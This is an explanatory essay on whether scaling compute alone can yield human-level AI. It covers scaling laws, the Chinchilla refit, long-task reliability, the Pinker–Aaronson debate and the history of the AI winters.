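# Can more compute alone produce human-level AI? The evidence from the AI winters and self-driving cars

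## What does it mean to say that compute alone is enough?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging known kinds of AI model is enough to reach human-level cognition. The debate is mostly about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the hypothesis is right, a company that keeps buying chips and using them to train larger models on more data will eventually have human-level AI. This means a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sceptics argue partly from history, since AI has been through "winters", when funding and belief fell sharply after unmet promises, and self-driving cars arrived years later than their makers had said they would. Much of the dispute is confused because the two sides are arguing about different versions of the hypothesis.

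### Networks, parameters and compute

A neural network is a program built from many simple, connected units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and a common rule is to pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The strengths w and the offset b are the network's parameters. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares them to knobs and puts their number in large language models at hundreds of billions.

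The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program compares this prediction with the token that follows in the text, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most labs now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker grades the answer, and an update makes the steps behind good answers more likely.

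Compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train and run a model. Every parameter takes part in a few multiplications and additions for every token, so training a model with twice the parameters on twice the text takes about four times the compute. Running the trained model takes more compute when it reasons at length before answering.

Developers make models larger mainly because this has worked, and predictably enough for researchers to fit formulas, called scaling laws, to the falling error. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. He explained that they know they will get a better result if they scale up the pre-training recipe of compute, data and network size, while research offers no such assurance.

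Scale also brought abilities that nobody had trained for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an early case to Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had not been trained on that exact task. The example supports scaling, but GPT-2's data was broader as well as bigger, and Amodei gives the breadth much of the credit.

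### One name, three claims

The strict hypothesis is that today's architecture (how the network's parts are connected) and training method will reach human-level AI if they are scaled up but not otherwise changed. Almost no one prominent defends this. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) described disbelief in it as roughly the consensus. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), 76% of 475 specialists thought it unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce general intelligence. The survey dates from March 2025, before most of the recent gains, so it deserves little weight as a forecast, but it does show that the strict claim was already a minority view among specialists.

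It would count against the strict claim if several tenfold increases in compute, with the same recipe, brought no improvement in some ability that people have. It would also count against the claim if the recipe ran out of another ingredient, such as text. Sutskever told Patel that the supply of text is finite, so pre-training must eventually give way to something else. In a sense it already has, since Sutskever said he had heard that labs now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. If human-level AI arrived next year, it would come from a recipe that nobody was using in 2020, and we still wouldn't know whether the 2020 recipe would have got there through size alone.

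The broad claim, which is more serious, is that compute is the main driver of progress, and that people with enormous computers will find the missing ideas by trying many things and keeping what works. Its strongest public statement is probably Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote in 2017 and told Patel he still believes. He argues that clever new methods matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable.

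Only one item on that list is compute. Another, an objective that keeps rewarding improvement, is an idea, and arguably one that is hard to find. Amodei replies that reinforcement learning is just another such objective and follows the same pattern as pre-training. He says scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise log-linearly with training, so each doubling of training adds roughly the same number of points. That is evidence that reinforcement learning scales, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was unimportant or that more pre-training would have made it unnecessary.

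The broad claim is harder to refute, because a defender can credit any successful invention to the compute that helped someone find it. Sutskever raised this problem when he asked whether a lab's discovery of a whole new way of training would count as scaling or just as a better use of resources. He thought the answer was ambiguous. It would count against the claim if a gap between models and people persisted through several large increases in compute and several changes of method, or if a small group with modest hardware and a new idea overtook the largest labs.

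The claim is also easier to test when a believer commits to a date, as Amodei has. He gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said it was crazy to think this won't happen by 2035. He said he might be wrong about work whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If models in 2035 can do every task a machine can grade but still fall short on the rest, that will count against the broad claim.

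The weak claim is that large compute is necessary but not sufficient. Sutskever's position is close to this. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything, since models still generalize "dramatically worse than people". He described the field as back in an age of research, only with big computers. Those computers still matter to him. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reported that in July 2026 his company announced a $5 billion investment from the chip-maker Nvidia, which also promised access to its newest hardware. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a roughly similar view. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of such opinions, reports him as saying that perhaps one or two big innovations are still needed.

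A human-level system would refute the weak claim if it ran on a modest computer or if somebody built it purely by enlarging an existing model. No such system exists, and most participants could comfortably accept the claim. Its weakness is that it leaves the timing open, since a missing idea might take one year to find or thirty.

So the disagreement, as far as there is one, is about whether ideas or compute are the scarcer input. Someone can believe in compute and still think that the labs are scaling the wrong thing. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the standard reference for the view that general methods with lots of computation beat hand-built human knowledge, yet he doubts language models. As Patel paraphrases the objection, anything with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom practice environments to learn Excel.

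Outsiders also have trouble telling which input produced a given gain. Infobae reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games the models have never seen, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. The models ran with the same minimal software both times, so the improvement came from the models themselves. But labs change compute, data and training methods together, so the score alone doesn't show whether the strict claim or the broad one is right. The surrounding software also matters. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with the minimal version and 99.1% with one adapted to its own memory features.

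### Where the best-known voices stand

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on December 1, 2026 that AI progress had sped up in 2026 and that he expects it to speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He had been blunter about scaling itself at Stanford, where he called betting against it "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He granted, though, that models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need judgment.

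Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Paris on September 16 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He is now building a different kind of system at his own company. In July, he acknowledged that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

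Sutskever's latest comment accompanied his signature on Pacing the Frontier (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies. He wrote that future AI will be extraordinarily powerful compared with anything that exists today. The comment does not address scaling, but it suggests that he does not expect AI to fizzle.

In February 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after around half a trillion dollars of investment. By November 2026 his emphasis had shifted, and in an interview covered by Infobae he complained that no company merely enlarges its models any more, while the public is left thinking that they do. He believes the labs have quietly wrapped their networks in conventional programming, which he had already argued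 in his newsletter post *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* can achieve a lot more than scaling alone. If he is right about what the labs do, their practice counts against the strict claim but poses little difficulty for the broad one.

### Human-level at what?

All three claims refer to human-level AI, which people define in very different ways. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* gives a common general definition: the ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks at a human level or above. OpenAI defines it in economic terms, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has used a narrower definition. R&D World reported that he expected AI that could handle almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer,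 and that he considered himself 70 to 80% of the way there.

When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, Brockman said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already declared AGI achieved, but he meant an agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Days before the Astra release, Altman called AGI a very poorly defined term at best.

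How close human-level AI seems depends most on whether the definition includes physical skill. By Brockman's computer-work standard, a system that can't drive, cook or change a dressing may still qualify, and there is a strong case that such a system is close or already here. OpenAI's economic standard is harder to apply. Much paid work happens in kitchens, hospital wards and lorries, but the definition requires only "most" valuable work, so the answer could depend on how one adds up the value. If the system must be able to do everything a competent adult can learn to do, including physical work, human-level AI is much further off.

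The word "learn" in the general definition causes a similar problem. Transformer points out that a language model's parameters are frozen once training ends, whereas a person keeps learning. Amodei answers that models adapt very well to the material in their context, which can be up to a million tokens long. Whether that counts as human-level learning is partly a matter of definition, but the definition chosen could move the date of human-level AI by years.

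### The two arguments from history

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, and the *New York Times* described it as the embryo of a machine that would one day walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field had turned to rules written by hand. The expert systems of the 1980s, which put a specialist's knowledge into such rules, saved one computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year. They also fell from favour, because people had to enter every rule, the programs didn't learn, and they failed on anything unforeseen. Sceptics conclude that promising methods reach limits, and that early success is little guide to where those limits are. The opposite reading is that Rosenblatt had roughly the right idea but far too small a computer, since current models are, as Transformer puts it, perceptrons all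 the way down. Expert systems fit that reading, because they were about as far from scaling as any approach in AI has been. Which reading is right depends on why particular programs failed. A larger computer helps if a program simply lacked computing power, but it does little against a combinatorial explosion, where the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the length of the problem.

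The argument from self-driving cars is that an impressive demonstration can be far from a working product. A car that copes with an ordinary trip can handle most of the miles but perhaps not most of the difficulty, much of which lies in the many situations that each occur rarely. Sceptics, among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks, see the same gap between an impressive AI demonstration and a system that can be left to work alone. The opposite reading is that the hard problem was solved, only later than promised. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has covered more than 200 million miles by Transformer's count. Both readings can be right, since the first is about how long the work takes and the second is about whether it succeeds. How much either matters depends on whether human-level AI includes physical skills. If it does, driving is part of the problem, and if not, driving is only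 an analogy. The analogy is also imperfect because a car has to be right almost every time before anyone can take the driver out, while people already get plenty of use from language models whose mistakes they can catch and correct.

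## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

The histories of the AI winters and self-driving cars matter more because nobody has a formula for how much compute human-level AI takes. Scaling laws are the closest thing to one. They predict a model's average error at guessing the next token, often very well, and developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. But they don't predict which skills a model with that error will have, and much of the argument about scale is about how error relates to skills.

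### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Researchers call the error the loss. For each token in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30. Researchers report the average over a large body of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, measured how this average changes with scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss fell in a nearly straight line as size, data or compute grew, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, meaning that each doubling multiplies the loss by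 the same factor, which was 0.95 for parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and the loss of a network with 6 wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This was encouraging for believers in scale because it suggested that size mattered far more than the details of the design.

The team also worked out how to use a fixed amount of compute, and concluded that most of it should go into model size. A lab with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The field followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

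Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this advice was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each training step and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through was worse than the same model would have reached in a run planned to end there. This distorted the comparison between short and long training.

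To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues spent roughly Gopher's compute on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the text. They called it Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly everything they tried. They also summed up their runs in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because some text is unpredictable. For example, nobody can know what comes after "the winning raffle ticket was number". A/N^a is the penalty for the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these exponents, ten times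 the parameters divides the size penalty by about 2.2, and ten times the text divides the data penalty by about 1.9.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For these values, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, and adding the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. If a developer uses ten times as many parameters and tokens, compute rises a hundredfold, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

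The constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the original fit was poor because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The correction makes the practical advice more consistent with Chinchilla itself, which used 20 tokens of text per parameter. The old constants imply about 70, and the new ones imply about 20.

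| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

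The refit raises the floor by 0.13, about as much as the old constants predict the loss would fall over the entire hundredfold increase. Their prediction of 1.81 for the larger model is even slightly below the new floor, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The floor is therefore a poor guide to how much room for improvement is left, because it is estimated by extending a curve far past any model in the data, and two fits to largely the same runs give different values for it.

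The fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 with a hundred times the compute is worth taking seriously. No model can get below a floor of 1.69, and the loss above that floor drops from 0.25 to 0.12, or by about half. Even a smaller difference in loss can accompany a clear difference in test scores. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected to be the best score in June 2023, more than a year later.

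A model can also go from very bad to good at solving certain problems while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the answer to a problem, and that a small model gives the right answer a 1% chance while a larger one gives it 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but this lowers the average over the hundred tokens by only 0.045.

The same improvement in loss could instead come from better guesses at surnames, boilerplate and the usual phrasing of football reports, since a token in a match report counts as much as a token in the last line of a proof. Halving the removable part of the loss again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute and 140 trillion tokens of text. Ilya Sutskever has pointed out that text is finite, which limits this approach because the penalty for limited data would remain even if the number of parameters were unlimited.

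### From loss to ability

The formula doesn't specify the loss at which a model becomes as capable as a person. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared this improvement to economic growth, which looks smooth in the aggregate but doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, including the mathematical part, but it scored worse on MMLU's college mathematics and formal logic questions. Someone who knew only the loss would have predicted improvement in both subjects. Some of the difference may be noise, since each subject's exam is fairly small.

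Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common such surprises are. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend at all. Small choices in the set-up could also change the pattern. One test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one team's experiments and a clean one in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

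This is good evidence against predicting abilities directly from a loss curve, but weaker evidence that abilities are unpredictable in principle. A test that is too hard for every small model gives no trend to extend, because all the scores are close to zero or to chance. The link between loss and ability is also stronger when fewer other factors vary. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this work, cites a finding that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even across different architectures, as long as they learned from the same data. What happens after pre-training weakens the link. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that it can cause wide differences between models trained with similar compute.

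Predictions have also been improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses records of earlier training runs to learn how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula.

A method from Stanford goes further, because it works even when the small models score nearly zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gradually make a hard test easier. In the simplest version, they show the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, and so on. A model that can't solve any of the problems alone will solve some with enough help, and its score rises smoothly as the help increases. More help affects the score much as more scale does, so they can fit one curve to both and use it to predict a large model's score without help.

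The team tried this on Delphi, a series of openly released models trained with different amounts of compute, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. In the best version, a stronger model that had seen the solution nudged the smaller model's choice of each token. The team then predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, using only models with at most a thousandth of its compute. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Simpler kinds of hint reduced the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge.

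That is an advance on the situation Lourie and colleagues described, and it weakens the claim that nobody can tell what a larger model will be able to do. Somebody still has to write the test and its solutions first. A developer can use the method to forecast a score on GSM8K, but not to discover a skill or failing that nobody has thought to test.

### Do small gains become large ones on long tasks?

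Even a tiny improvement per step might be worth a lot if a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this into a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it completes with probability s therefore has about

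H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. Taking s as one half, a model that is right 90% of the time manages about 7 steps. At 99% it manages 69, and at 99.9% about 693. On a test of single steps, the move from 99% to 99.9% would look like the last crumbs of progress, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, named a word each turn, and asked it to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

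The models failed so early partly because each mistake made the next one more likely. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later turns, and making them larger didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one go without writing out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Scale helped on this test, but changing how models were trained and how they used compute when answering helped far more.

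The same compounding may explain how AI agents do on realistic work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. It can be 99% reliable only on tasks about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires tasks about a tenth as long.

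Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the risk of failure probably falls as the agent gets further into the task, rather than staying constant. METR's figures are also more consistent with a falling risk. With a constant risk, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

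Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of this kind cannot show whether the risk rises or falls during a task. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the hard ones account for most of the failures among short tasks, and the risk will seem to decline even when it is constant or rising within each task. Zhao proposes running the same agent on the same task several times. In one count he cites, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. This suggests that failures depend more on whether the agent can do the task than on random slips. If so, cutting the rate of small errors will let the agent complete much longer tasks of some kinds but won't help with others.

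### Pinker and Aaronson on what can be scaled

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about the gap between scale and ability in June 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* contains Pinker's opening essay, a reply and a rejoinder. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been collecting GPT-3's blunders, and the writer Scott Alexander had predicted that each new version would stop making its predecessor's mistakes.

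Pinker doubted that prediction, but his main objection was to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a system can have more of. He defined it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, each combination of goal and environment calls for a different intelligence, and a strategy that is clever in one may be stupid in another. He therefore considered "general intelligence" an empty phrase and expected "just better and better gadgets". He granted that GPT-3 was superb at extending text and had refuted his intuitions about what a huge network could do. But he argued that people don't use language to extend text, and that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief.

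Aaronson replied that GPT-3 had already "refuted confident predictions that no such thing would work", which was a reason to take the next prediction of failure less seriously. He admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a program that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. Almost anyone would call that superintelligent, he argued, so the remaining question is whether engineers can build it. He expected us to learn a lot over the rest of the decade, and listed things to look for, such as whether larger models would reject absurd premises, stop contradicting themselves and produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses.

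Pinker was not persuaded by Aaronson's example of an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster. He wrote that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", and that more speed would not have improved Einstein's politics. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search hardly helps, and that science has to wait for experiments. On search, Aaronson replied that his example assumed Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and then added speed. That seems logically right, but it also concedes something to Pinker, because the example depends mainly on the talent, which speed only multiplies. Davis argued similarly in the comments that a mediocre physicist of 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would probably have produced thousands of mediocre papers.

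Later models have settled some of this. Pinker was right about how few people relied on GPT-3, but people now routinely use its successors for email, articles and legal drafts. Systems descended from text predictors have also produced original proofs, well before the end of the decade, which disproves the claim that they could never do original mathematics.

It is less clear that scaling explains this success. Pinker had contrasted larger models with models that incorporate different mechanisms, and the systems of 2026 are not simply a larger GPT-3, since labs have added reinforcement learning and long reasoning before an answer. Their success refutes his doubts about where the technology was heading but doesn't show that size alone would have been enough. A comment by the computer scientist Boaz Barak has held up well. He pointed out that charts of ability against size nearly always use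 a logarithmic scale for size, so a model ten times bigger is usually somewhat better rather than ten times better. He expected new ideas to be more likely than scale alone to produce abrupt gains.

The evidence on whether intelligence is one quantity is mixed. Chinchilla improved on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects after a single change in how its makers divided their compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every goal needs a separate intelligence. The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined fit Pinker's view better, because scale did not improve performance on all of them together. But the question may matter less than either man thought. Barak suggested asking whether one system could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely, and that question can be answered even if general intelligence is not a coherent idea.

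The later models provide little evidence on Pinker's other question, whether the human mind works like GPT-3. He noted that GPT-3 had needed about half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child gets pretty good at language after three years. He also said that a machine can match a human skill by a very different route, so the models' proofs and legal briefs don't show whether the mind works as they do. They also don't resolve his point about experiments. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is a poor test of how much AI could speed up a science that has to wait for clinical trials.

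## What happened in the AI winters?

Scaling laws can't show whether a method will stall short of human-level AI, so sceptics point to earlier methods that did stall. The usual account has two AI winters, which Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, plus several smaller setbacks. "Winter" can refer to reduced research funding, less confidence in the research or slower technical progress, and these did not always happen together. Technical progress matters most for the argument about scale, because a method that stops improving has probably reached a limit, whereas funders can lose patience with a method that works decades later.

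### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, as predicting that machine translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years".

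Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how limited the system was. It had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings and six rules. The stem "ugl-" can belong to the Russian word for angle or the word for coal, so one rule checked the ending and translated "ugla" as "angle" and "uglya" as "coal". Another swapped neighbouring words, which turned "gyeneral mayor" into "major general". The rules could look only at adjacent items and choose between at most two English equivalents. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Reporters were most impressed by about 20 sentences on general topics, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences. Adding more rules of the same kind would not have produced a general translator. When Georgetown won a grant for a full-scale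 project in 1956, its researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

The demonstration did attract money. US agencies spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related work up to 1965, according to a National Academies table. The Department of Defense provided $11.9 million of this, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is closer to the true figure for American machine translation research, because the total included other linguistics research and probably a lot of computer equipment.

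In 1964 these funders had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the work they were funding. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and it saw no immediate prospect of it. In one study, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Editors could correct the output, but at Georgetown the corrected version took slightly longer to produce and cost more than an ordinary translation.

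Part of the committee's case was that the United States had plenty of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and not those of business. He also objects to its comparison of the 1954 sentences with the clumsier output of systems from the 1960s, because the earlier program only had to translate sentences its makers had chosen. That objection seems fair, but it also supports a warning from the committee's chairman, John Pierce, that small-scale experiments with language had proved "seriously deceptive". Pierce wanted research to continue, and recommended $2.5–3 million a year for basic work on computers and language, on a scale large enough to face the real problems.

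Hutchins writes that the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years and persuaded outsiders that the whole idea was hopeless. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, thought the field might be left with "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But funding had been unsteady for years before the report. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. Georgetown's project had received nothing after 1963. The report was right that the translations were poor and that no fix was in sight.

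### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks faced a mathematical objection. Frank Rosenblatt built his best-known perceptron, the Mark I, with military funding as an experiment in image recognition. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a 400-pixel camera fed signals through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. Critics often accused Rosenblatt of exaggeration. The sociologist of science Olazaran (1993) examines that charge in his history of the controversy but declines to take sides.

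In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such a machine could never learn if it had only one layer of adjustable weights. The standard example is exclusive or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
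|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, subtracting one b cannot make the sum smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero. This contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so no amount of training will find a set that works.

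A middle layer solves the problem. One unit in it switches on when at least one input is 1 (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and another switches on only when both are (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). An output unit then computes XOR by switching on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do this, as the course notes *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* point out. But researchers lacked a good way to train them, because a weight in the middle affects the answer only through other weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train them with back-propagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed.

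The proof was correct, but it applied only to a narrow class of network. Much of the field treated it as if it covered all neural networks, and lost much more confidence in them than the evidence justified. Elaine Rich gave the approach two sentences in her 1983 textbook, one of which said that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. Funding cuts are harder to blame in this case, because the approach may never have had much funding. *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online history from KubeDojo, lists a Navy research official among those who remarked that the Navy gave Rosenblatt much less than the Pentagon's research agency gave his rivals. Some work continued in engineering schools under the name pattern recognition.

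### The Lighthill report and its critics

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains several replies to it.

Lighthill approved of practical automation, and of computer models that helped biologists and psychologists study the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". This included general problem-solving programs as well as physical robots, and he thought it had failed by its own standards. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans and a hundred billion eleven-step plans. Lighthill wrote that the people most involved in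 automatic theorem proving now admitted that the explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain from more powerful computers.

He argued that the programs that did work contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. Chess programs played as well as good county club players, and he credited this mostly to the people who had worked out how to score a position.

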